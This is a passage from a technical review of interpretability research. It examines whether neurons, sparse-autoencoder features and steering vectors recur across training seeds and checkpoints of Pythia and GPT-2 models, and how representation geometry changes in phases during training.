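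In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) report that all SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and that an earlier success in matching their features probably depended on this. They also found that SAEs with different seeds can share as few as 30 percent of their features even when trained on the same model, which makes a 99 percent match between two models even more suspicious.

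McCann's practical advice still holds despite this problem. It is better to test a dictionary on the other model's activations, because a high cosine between the two models' dictionaries does not show that the dictionary works on that model.

### Do steering vectors transfer?

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream to change the model's output. McCann built three for seed 1 of Pythia-70M, one each for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Each vector is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of 20 sentences. McCann then added these vectors, unrotated, to layer 3 of other seeds.

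The effect on the other seeds was 1.8 to 10 times as large as on seed 1, and McCann calls this "inverted" transfer. The name is misleading because the experiment measured KL divergence, which shows how much the output distribution changed but not whether, for instance, a positive-sentiment vector made the text more negative. If the runs' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the vector would point in an unrelated direction in the other runs, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 to the right one, rather than in the opposite direction. The experiment does show that unrotated vectors disturb other runs, which is a good reason not to reuse them.

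According to the paper's abstract, one Procrustes fit is enough to transfer steering vectors as well as SAEs. The Pythia experiment did not test this, and McCann's blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) lists it as a prediction. R maps the second model's activations onto the first's, so a vector v from the first model should become vRᵀ in the second. A proper test would also need a signed measure, such as the change in probability of positive words.

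The toy model helps show when an unrotated vector can work. In one group of runs, McCann froze the input and output weights at the values the first run had learned. A vector that shifts the model's count of open brackets then had almost the same effect in other runs, with a ratio of 1.02 at one strength. Another vector, which suppresses the signal for invalid sequences, needed about four times the strength. The shared output weights probably force all runs to store the bracket count in the same direction, but separately trained Pythia models share no such weights.

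### Native axes against random axes

De Varda and colleagues tested the native axes directly by comparing Pythia-160M with a second seed of the same model and with 11 other models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. (Mamba is not a transformer but also has a residual stream.) They ran each model on 627 sentences and averaged the activations over the tokens in each sentence, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation to avoid massive activations.

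They then calculated the best-match correlation between two models, once with native axes and once after randomly rotating one of the models. Rotation preserves the geometry, so any drop in correlation must be due to the axes. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after rotation. The gap, 0.021 before rounding (95% interval 0.016 to 0.027), was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia seeds matched best, at 0.30, but their gap was about the same.

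Random axes score so high partly because the researcher chooses the best match from hundreds. Also, if two streams share a few directions with large variance, almost any axis will overlap with some of them. An uncorrected best match of 0.27 would therefore be poor evidence for shared units.

All 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, so they aren't independent, and the p-value of 0.0005, which assumes they are, is too low. But the group found the same preference when comparing each model separately with human brain activity during reading and with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. Native axes beat random ones for all 12 models on brain activity and for 9 to 12 models on linguistic properties, depending on the task.

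The group also searched for the rotation that produces the best single-unit matches and tested it on held-out sentences. This rotation did far better than the native axes in the comparisons with models and linguistic properties, so most of what two models share lies in directions that don't coincide with single coordinates. The difference was smaller for the brain data. In one experiment, which used all voxels in the language regions, the average correlations were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation.

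To find out when the preference arises, de Varda and colleagues compared two seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, at 29 checkpoints. At step 0, the average gap was 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. This is expected, because initial weights drawn from a bell curve have almost no preferred axes. By the end of training, the gap was 0.014 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.018). It grew at every size, mostly after step 30,000, and was still growing at the last checkpoint.

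The preference is therefore mainly learned rather than architectural. But the paper compares only one pair of runs per size and doesn't identify their seeds. The seeds matter at 410M, where seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes.

The raw match scores, by contrast, peaked between steps 500 and 2,000 in the four larger sizes, for both native and random axes, then dropped and only partly recovered. Over the same period, the similarity of the distances between sentences, a measure that is unaffected by rotation, kept rising in the 160M and 410M models. Someone who tracked only the native match score would conclude that the runs grew apart after step 2,000, and would miss both the growing preference for native axes and the converging geometry.

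### Could McCann's tests have detected the preference?

McCann ran three tests on the fitted rotations. If the preference that de Varda and colleagues found is real, R should not be exactly random, and at least one of the tests should detect this, provided any of them is sensitive enough.

The simplest test measured the distance between R and the identity matrix I. Multiplying out the square gives

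‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where the trace tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Entry k on the diagonal is the cosine between axis k and the direction to which R turns it. McCann found an average distance of 31.99, almost exactly the √1024 = 32 expected for a random rotation. By the formula, this means only that the trace is about 0.3, or 0.0006 per coordinate.

A trace near zero shows that coordinate 100 in one run doesn't correspond to coordinate 100 in the other, but it could still correspond to coordinate 731. If every coordinate had a perfect counterpart under a different number, the trace would be 0 and the distance exactly 32. Nothing in the architecture or the initialization distinguishes one coordinate number from another, so separately initialized runs should give a trace near zero whether or not they have preferred axes.

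The eigenvalue test has the same weakness. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on a circle. McCann compared their angles with those of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. No pair of runs had a gap above 0.0104, and the p-values were about 1.

But eigenvalues contain no information about the native axes. Rotating both streams by the same matrix Q turns R into QᵀRQ, which has the same eigenvalues but a different relation to the coordinates. Even a pure renumbering of the coordinates would pass the test. A random renumbering of 512 items consists of about seven cycles, and the eigenvalues of each cycle are evenly spaced around the unit circle. The gap would be at most about 0.013, and the test only rejects above roughly 0.06.

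The p-values of 1 aren't additional evidence of randomness either, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent values, and the eigenvalues of a single rotation are spread more evenly than independent draws. The average cosine of the angles adds no evidence beyond the trace, because it is the trace divided by 512. McCann reports that this average matches the random prediction of 0.0006.

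Only the last test could have detected a preference for native axes. McCann searched for the renumbering P closest to R and found a distance of 29.6, with a spread of 0.03. McCann attributes the drop from 32 to the search, which would find a somewhat closer match even for a random matrix. This is right in principle, but McCann reports no distance for random rotations.

A rough estimate is possible. The entries of a random rotation in 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, and the largest of the 512 entries in a row averages about 0.135. Even if every row could use its largest entry, these would add up to only 69. The expected distance for a random rotation is therefore at least about

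√(1024 − 2 · 69) ≈ 29.77

McCann's 29.6 is slightly closer than that. About five coordinates with perfect counterparts, or many with a slight tendency to match, would account for the difference. But if the search was also allowed to flip signs, the estimate drops to 29.61 and the difference disappears. Settling this would take a simulation with random rotations, but the result doesn't exclude a small preference for native axes, and may be a sign of one.

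The two papers' measurements are therefore compatible. The same coordinate number doesn't mean the same thing in two runs, and most shared structure is not aligned with single coordinates, so a random rotation is a good first approximation of how the runs are related. McCann's stronger conclusion, that the rotation is drawn uniformly at random, does not follow from tests that mostly don't examine the native axes.

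A better test would use the same nine runs and measure the kurtosis of the individual entries of R. For a random rotation, the kurtosis is almost exactly 3, while even a few coordinates with close counterparts would produce a heavier tail. The test should exclude first tokens, because massive activations could produce such a tail by themselves.

### The same run at two checkpoints

McCann also compared two checkpoints of a single run, steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70M seed 1, at layer 3. An SAE trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.907 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A Procrustes rotation raised the second figure to 0.73. By these scores alone, the two checkpoints look almost as incompatible as two separate runs.

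The rotation itself tells a different story. Its distance from the identity was 16.81, and the formula above gives

tr(R) = (1024 − 16.81²) / 2 ≈ 371

or about 0.72 per coordinate. A typical axis therefore still points largely in its old direction. McCann describes 16.81 as about half the distance between separate runs and infers that training covers about half of the space of rotations. But distance is not proportional to volume in that space. The trace of a random rotation has a standard deviation of about 1, so a value of 371 would practically never occur by chance. Coordinate numbers do carry over between these two checkpoints, as one would expect when one set of weights develops out of the other.

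Negative explained variance between seeds is not by itself evidence of unrelated axes, because an SAE can do worse than predicting the mean even when most axes have kept their identity. The activations may also have grown in size or their mean may have shifted, and an SAE's encoder is sensitive to both changes.

The distance can also overstate how much the coordinates differ. In the toy model, McCann compared steps 30,000 and 58,000 and found a distance of 10.4 at the input, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Yet without any rotation, the SAE still explained at least 90% of the variance. This is probably because the toy model has only nine meaningful tokens, so its input vectors occupy a small part of the 64-dimensional space. The data don't constrain the Procrustes rotation in the remaining dimensions, so it is arbitrary there but still counts fully towards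 the distance. A similar effect could make the rotations between Pythia seeds look more random than they are, if much of the 512-dimensional stream has little variance. Reporting the match separately for high- and low-variance directions would show how large this effect is.

McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the most dubious part of the work, because it covers one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one seed. All 154 checkpoints are public for each of the nine seeds, so a curve of tr(R)/d over training would be easy to compute. It would show when a run's axes settle, and whether that is before or after step 30,000, when the preference for native axes grows fastest.

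## Neurons and dictionary features matched across runs

Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream need not change what a transformer computes, but the same is not true of the neurons in its feedforward layers. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the output of such a layer is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalized residual-stream vector and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each of these entries is a neuron. Its activation determines how much of a fixed direction, one column of W_out, the layer adds to the stream. Because σ treats every neuron separately, renumbering the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged, but rotating them does not. A neuron could therefore have a single counterpart in another run even if no coordinate of the stream does.

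### How many neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons across Stanford's GPT-2 runs, using five seeds each of the small and medium models. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile and correlated every neuron in one run with every neuron in the other four. A neuron's best match in another run is the neuron there whose activations correlate most highly with its own.

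To correct for chance matches, the group repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average over the other runs of (best match − best match after rotation)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but noted that no threshold is principled. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.80 and an average baseline of 0.35 has an excess of 0.45, just below the threshold.

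By this criterion, 1.23 percent of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models get larger. But Pythia-160M has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small, so size alone can't explain its lower share.

Neurons with a good match in one run usually had one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the gap between the best match in the most similar run and in the least similar run averaged only 0.105. These neurons typically activated rarely but strongly, and many had a simple interpretation. Some responded to a single word or letter, others to a comma in the previous token, a position in the text or a topic such as medicine.

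These correlations only show when a neuron activates. To study what neurons write, the group multiplied each neuron's output direction by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. These effects can be compared between runs without aligning their coordinates, because the tokens are the same. Prediction neurons raise the scores of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower them. In all five GPT-2 medium runs, prediction neurons became increasingly common in the second half of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models between 410M and 6.9B parameters showed largely the same pattern. So the mix of neuron types at each depth recurs much more reliably than the individual neurons do.

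One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium run writes a large vector to the stream that hardly changes the ranking of tokens. The final normalization then shrinks everything else in the stream, which makes the model's prediction less confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small, but they examined only one run of each size, so this finding has much less support across seeds than the pattern of prediction and suppression.

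### Universal neurons over training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, combined seeds with checkpoints. They compared the five GPT-2 small runs at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, which are 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through training. They used 5 million tokens and the same random-rotation baseline. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gives these shares of universal neurons:

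| Training step | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the 4.16 percent for GPT-2 small above. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess over four other runs and then applied the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of runs and then averaged the percentages. A neuron that matches well in only one other run can therefore count towards Nandan and colleagues' shares but not towards the 4.16 percent.

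The group defined persistence as the probability that a neuron is universal at a later checkpoint, given that it was universal at an earlier one:

persistence = P(universal at t₂ | universal at t₁)

Of the neurons that were universal at step 100,000, more than 80 percent were still universal at step 200,000. The share was above 90 percent in layers 10 and 11 but lower in layers 3 to 5. It would be about 5 percent if universality at the two checkpoints were unrelated. Turnover is still considerable. Universal neurons made up 4.74 percent of all neurons at step 100,000, and with 80 percent persistence, only 3.8 percent of all neurons would be universal at both checkpoints. About a third of the universal neurons at step 200,000 would therefore be new, though some of them probably crossed the threshold by a small margin.

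Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their checkpoints start too late to show this. At step 100,000, the share of neurons that were universal had already reached 83 percent of its value at step 300,000. Stanford released hundreds of earlier checkpoints for these runs, which could be used to find when the share rose.

To test whether universal neurons matter, the group set these neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. According to the paper, removing all non-universal neurons instead had minimal effect. That is hard to believe as worded, because GPT-2 would then barely need 95 percent of its feedforward neurons. Perhaps the control removed only a sample of them. The experiment would then show that universal neurons matter more than typical ones, which is plausible but a weaker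 claim.

### The seed of the model and the seed of the SAE

Neurons are part of the language model, so only the model's seed matters in these comparisons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds a second seed, the SAE seed, which sets the dictionary's initial weights and sometimes the order of its training activations.

Paulo and Belrose varied only the SAE seed. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect a feature, and once on the decoder directions, which write it back. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7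 in each.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. The 30 percent mentioned earlier was for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Both results concern feedforward outputs, so they are not estimates for the residual stream. Residual-stream SAEs agreed less than feedforward SAEs did in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, nine in total, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of recurring, independently in each SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much easier to find again than others. Some of the features that did not recur were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted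 its activations well.

### Unstable features in a shared region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the chance of recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine ≥ 0.7) / 95

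The average was about 0.75. Features counted as stable if p was at least 0.95, which was true of 52 percent of the dictionary, and as unstable if p was at most 0.05, which was true of 10 percent. The other 38 percent were in between, so comparing stable with unstable features leaves them out.

Unstable features activated on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles. To compare their importance, the group removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, using four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. Removing stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

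Unstable features need not be noise, because two SAEs can describe the same region of the stream with different directions. For an invented example in three dimensions, suppose the dictionaries contain these features:

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −1) / 3 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 2) / 3 |
| Feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 2) / 3 |

Both dictionaries span exactly the same space, so a comparison of subspaces would find perfect agreement. But the best cosine for every feature is 0.67, so matching single features at a threshold of 0.7 would find none.

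Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different SAEs point into a similar region. They trained a classifier to recognize unstable features in one SAE by their direction, and it worked about as well on other SAEs, with F1 scores of around 0.7. But by the paper's measure, unstable features occupy about 60 percent of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 percent for stable ones. Two spaces that large overlap a good deal by chance, so the classifier is better evidence than the overlap itself.

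The group also built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of recurring. This shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the group notes that it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause.

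More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active for each token. An older type, which penalizes the total size of the activations, had under 1 percent unstable features but reconstructed the stream less accurately.

The study also included SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, a control similar to step 0. Few of their features were stable, but automatically generated descriptions of those features could still score well. Recurrence of a dictionary feature across SAE seeds is therefore a better sign that the language model has learned something than a convincing description of the feature.

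### What a match percentage depends on

In the three-dimensional example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 would raise the share of matched features from 0 to 100 percent. Real distributions are smoother, but in the neuron table above, each increase of 0.1 in the threshold still roughly halves the share of universal neurons. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cosine threshold, the stable share of every SAE type fell, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons at the same threshold are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, and a curve over several thresholds is better still.

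The choice of summary statistic also matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine is above 0.7, and a stricter share that requires the encoder and decoder to agree. For the invented dictionaries, the first two would be 0.67 and 0 percent, so the same dictionaries could appear to agree moderately or not at all. The pairing method seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same matches whether they paired features one-to-one or took each feature's nearest neighbour, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues.

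Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found much lower percentages in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a study of how features change when a model is pruned (some of its weights are set to zero). They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched between SAEs trained with different seeds.

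Limited training data is a likely reason for the low figures, which may reflect undertrained dictionaries more than the three language models. These SAEs were trained on 1.5 million different tokens, repeated many times, while the Pythia-160M SAEs of Paulo and Belrose were trained on 8 billion. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement increases with training.

Borobia and colleagues argue that the statistics of the whole feature population are stable even though individual features are not. Match rates were almost the same for every pair of seeds and fell in a similar way as pruning became more severe. This support is fairly narrow because the stable statistic is mainly the match rate itself. The distribution of prediction and suppression neurons over depth, which recurred in all five GPT-2 medium runs, is a stronger example.

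The SAE seed may have affected the paper's comparison of original and pruned models. With light pruning, 50 to 80 percent of features matched between SAEs trained on the original model and on the pruned one. That is much higher than the match between two SAEs trained on the same model, which seems odd. Borobia and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their measurements reflect pruning rather than chance. But they used SAE seed 0 as the reference. If the SAEs for both models started from seed 0, their shared initial directions could have inflated the match, as probably happened with McCann's dictionaries.

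This might also explain the paper's main finding, that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. A TopK SAE mostly updates a feature when it is active, so rare features should stay closest to their starting point. Repeating the comparison with a different SAE seed for the pruned model would test this explanation.

### Several SAEs for each of several runs

To separate the two seeds, a researcher needs several model runs and several SAEs for each run, all with different SAE seeds. Statisticians call this a nested design, because each SAE belongs to only one run. A measurement on SAE j of run i is then

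y_ij = μ + m_i + s_ij

where μ is the overall average, m_i the effect of the model run and s_ij the effect of the SAE.

In an invented example, the measurement is how accurately the best single feature in a dictionary detects plural subjects, in percent:

| Model run | First SAE | Second SAE | Third SAE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| C | 72 | 84 | 78 | 78 |

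Within each run, the variance between SAEs is 36. The variance of the three run averages is 16, but part of this comes from the SAEs as well, since each average covers only three of them. Subtracting that part gives

model variance = 16 − 36/3 = 4

So the SAE seed accounts for an estimated 36 of the total variance of 40, or 90 percent. With only the first SAE of each run, the researcher would have seen accuracies of 70, 80 and 72, a variance of 28, and might have attributed all of it to the language models. Three runs still give a very rough estimate, and differences between the run averages at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if the model seed had no effect.

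The example avoids matching features between runs, but a study that does match them needs a baseline from within a run. If two SAEs trained on the same model share 42 percent of their features, then 40 percent shared between two model runs would suggest that the models hardly differ, while 10 percent would suggest a large difference. A study can match features between runs by correlating their activations on the same tokens, as with neurons, or by comparing decoder directions after a rotation that aligns the residual streams.

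The compute needed is manageable for small models. Training nine SAEs on each of ten Pythia-160M runs would mean 90 SAEs in total, fewer than the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a single model.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Checkpoints raise the same matching problem, since a separate SAE for each one would add its own random variation. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided it by training one dictionary on several checkpoints at once. The method, called a crosscoder, computes one set of feature strengths f from the activations x_c of all checkpoints c:

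f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c. Feature 500 has a single strength for each token but a separate direction in each checkpoint's stream. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over the checkpoints, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The group trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints where grammatical accuracy or the activations changed markedly. The Pythia checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000). Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90 percent.

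To date a feature, the group measured its effect on agreement at each checkpoint. For a prompt such as "The octopi", let

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when its strength is set to zero, so a positive value means that the feature helps the model choose the correct verb. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so the group estimated the effects from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share:

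RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. For Pythia at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns that denote people scored (0.02, 0.68, 0.30), so it mattered mostly from the second checkpoint on. A feature for prepositions scored (0.00, 0.01, 0.99).

These scores show when a feature begins to influence the output, which may be later than when it appears in the stream. They can also make a gradual change look sudden, because the group set effects below 0.1 to zero. If a feature's effect rose from 0.09 to 0.12 between two checkpoints, its scores would be 0 and 1. The formula also ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that first hurts and later helps would appear to play the same role at both checkpoints.

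Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models first detect specific tokens and later detect more abstract grammatical categories. In Pythia, many features that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to particular word endings or to single nouns such as "woman". Later features responded to broader classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. OLMo changed similarly but kept more of its simple detectors. In BLOOM, features specific to one language gave way to features shared between languages, mainly those written in the Latin script.

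The individual features fit this account less well. Of the nine features specific to Pythia's last checkpoint in the three-checkpoint comparison, two only detect line breaks and one has no interpretation. In one test of BLOOM on French and English, six features were specific to the last checkpoint. One detects punctuation, and the group could not interpret the other five.

To check RelIE, the group removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. An alternative score, based only on the length of a feature's decoder directions, reached 0.787 and 0.843. These results show that the gradient estimates are a good substitute for removing features, but not that the features are reliable, since both measurements use the same dictionary.

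The group also trained each crosscoder with three seeds, but used them to average reconstruction quality and did not report whether the same features recurred. These crosscoders use an activity penalty rather than TopK. The penalty made ordinary SAEs more stable in the GPT-2 experiments, so differences between seeds may be mild here. In the crosscoder for Pythia's last three checkpoints, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. The dictionary therefore misses more of what the model uses at the final checkpoint, and features that form late are the most likely to be absent.

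Bayazit and colleagues studied one training run of each model, and the three models also differ in corpus and tokenizer. The order in which Pythia-1B's features appear could be specific to its one run. PolyPythias has no repeated runs at 1 billion parameters, but it has ten at 410 million, with the same four checkpoints. Training several crosscoders on each of those runs would show whether the shift from specific tokens to grammatical categories recurs, and how much its timing depends on the crosscoder's own seed.

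## Phases in the geometry of representations during training

Crosscoders track individual features through training. A coarser method summarizes the whole set of activation vectors at each checkpoint with one or two numbers. If those numbers do not change when the activation space is rotated, a researcher can compare them between runs without matching features or aligning coordinates.

### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

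The effective rank of a matrix is the exponential of the entropy of its normalized singular values. Studies of activations usually apply it to the covariance matrix of the vectors, whose singular values are the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal directions. With p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j as the share of variance in direction i,

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 and give an effective rank of about 2.6.

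Related measures give different numbers for the same vectors, so their values are not interchangeable. Normalizing the singular values of the activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, gives 3.6 for the second example. The participation ratio, 1/Σp_i², gives 1.9. All three measures usually fall as variance becomes more concentrated.

The second common statistic is eigenvalue decay, the exponent α in an approximate power law:

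λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

With four directions and α = 1, the variances are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the effective rank is 3.5. With α = 2, they are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the effective rank is 2.4. A larger α means the variance is more concentrated. Effective rank can't exceed the width of the model, so wider models can reach higher values, but α has no such limit.

### Collapse, expansion, compression

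In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured both statistics in Pythia models with 160M to 12B parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1B and 7B. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and kept only the last layer's vector for the last token, which excludes the massive activations on the first token.

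While the training loss fell steadily, the effective rank dropped quickly at first, grew two- to threefold, then fell again as α rose. The paper calls these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers, and the curves had similar shapes with other sample sizes, text lengths and datasets.

In both families, the collapse is short and coincides with the learning rate's initial rise, and the other two phases take up the rest of training. The paper marks the boundaries between phases on its plots but does not list the steps where they fall. For OLMo 2 7B, it places step 1,000 in the first phase, when the model's output was repetitive and unrelated to the prompt. The same model may have gone through another expansion and compression late in training, so long training runs may have more than three phases.

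*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) used a different measure, estimating how much information a model's representations carry about the input and about the output. The representations of its 7B model expanded and then compressed, but those of its 1B model behaved markedly differently. Other measures of compression at 1B therefore don't necessarily follow the three phases seen in effective rank at that size.

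### Memorization and task performance

To connect the phases to behavior, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with a lookup model built from the training corpus. The lookup model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On the trivia questions they used, this ending was at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers therefore mostly measures how well a language model has learned short word sequences.

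This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, rose mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models first learn short-range statistics and later learn to use longer contexts.

The timing fits this account, but the statistical support is weaker than it looks. Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, with p-values as low as 3 × 10⁻⁹. But checkpoints of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that both drift during training will correlate. The negative sign is also misleading, because accuracy improved during the expansion too, when effective rank was rising.

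Removing the ten directions with the largest variance left Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.849 compared with 0.838. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, about the level of guessing among four options. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use the full spectrum. But effective rank weights directions by their variance, so a change in rank could mostly reflect directions that the model hardly needs for this task.

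### A proposed cause

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small model with linear features and a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss. Its classes represent tokens. The frequent classes separate first, as the features and the classifier align. The representation then expands while predictions for those classes become more confident. When the rare classes begin to separate, there are too few dimensions for each class to have its own, so the model reuses the dominant direction and the effective rank falls.

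The compression occurred only when some classes were more frequent than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. With equal frequencies or enough dimensions, the rank kept growing. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the rank grew and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and vocabularies are much larger than the models' width.

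The mathematical argument is less complete than the simulation. Li and colleagues prove that each singular value grows in proportion to its current size, which they call selection bias. Proportional growth alone doesn't change the effective rank, because doubling every singular value leaves each one's share of the total unchanged. For the effective rank to fall, the dominant direction must also grow at a higher rate than the others. The proof also assumes linear features and inputs that don't interfere with each other, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that this mechanism operates in Pythia.

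### Two later studies

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They measured how the token vectors vary within each of 96 long documents, using the participation ratio instead of effective rank. They excluded the final block, the first 16 tokens and any token with an unusually long vector. In the later layers, the ratio dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. The median ratio from step 6,000 onward was 79, and the ratio at the last checkpoint was 27.

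This study shows that the pattern does not depend on Li and colleagues' choice of token, layer, text or formula. But it used the same training run of Pythia-1.4B as they did, so it provides no evidence about whether the pattern appears with other seeds.

Song and colleagues also measured how far apart the documents' average vectors were. This distance and the participation ratio together define a region that contains the later layers of eight trained models from other families. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of later-layer measurements inside the region rose from almost zero to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. But there is no checkpoint between those steps, so a fairly steady change over the 256 updates would produce the same measurements.

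At step 0, 89 percent of the measurements were already in the region, but they were only passing through it, because each layer of the untrained network moved them further in almost the same direction. Someone who compared only their positions at the first and last checkpoints would have missed the change and might have attributed the pattern to the architecture.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested whether training on artificial data first helps a model learn language. They trained 254M-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, starting from random weights or from weights already trained on logical derivations, formal languages or simple algorithms. Using the same two statistics as Li and colleagues, they found expansion followed by compression, with timing that varied between layers. The model first trained on logic had the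 lowest effective rank in the compression phase and the highest average accuracy on 17 language tasks, 87.4 percent compared with 77.3 percent for the model that started from random weights.

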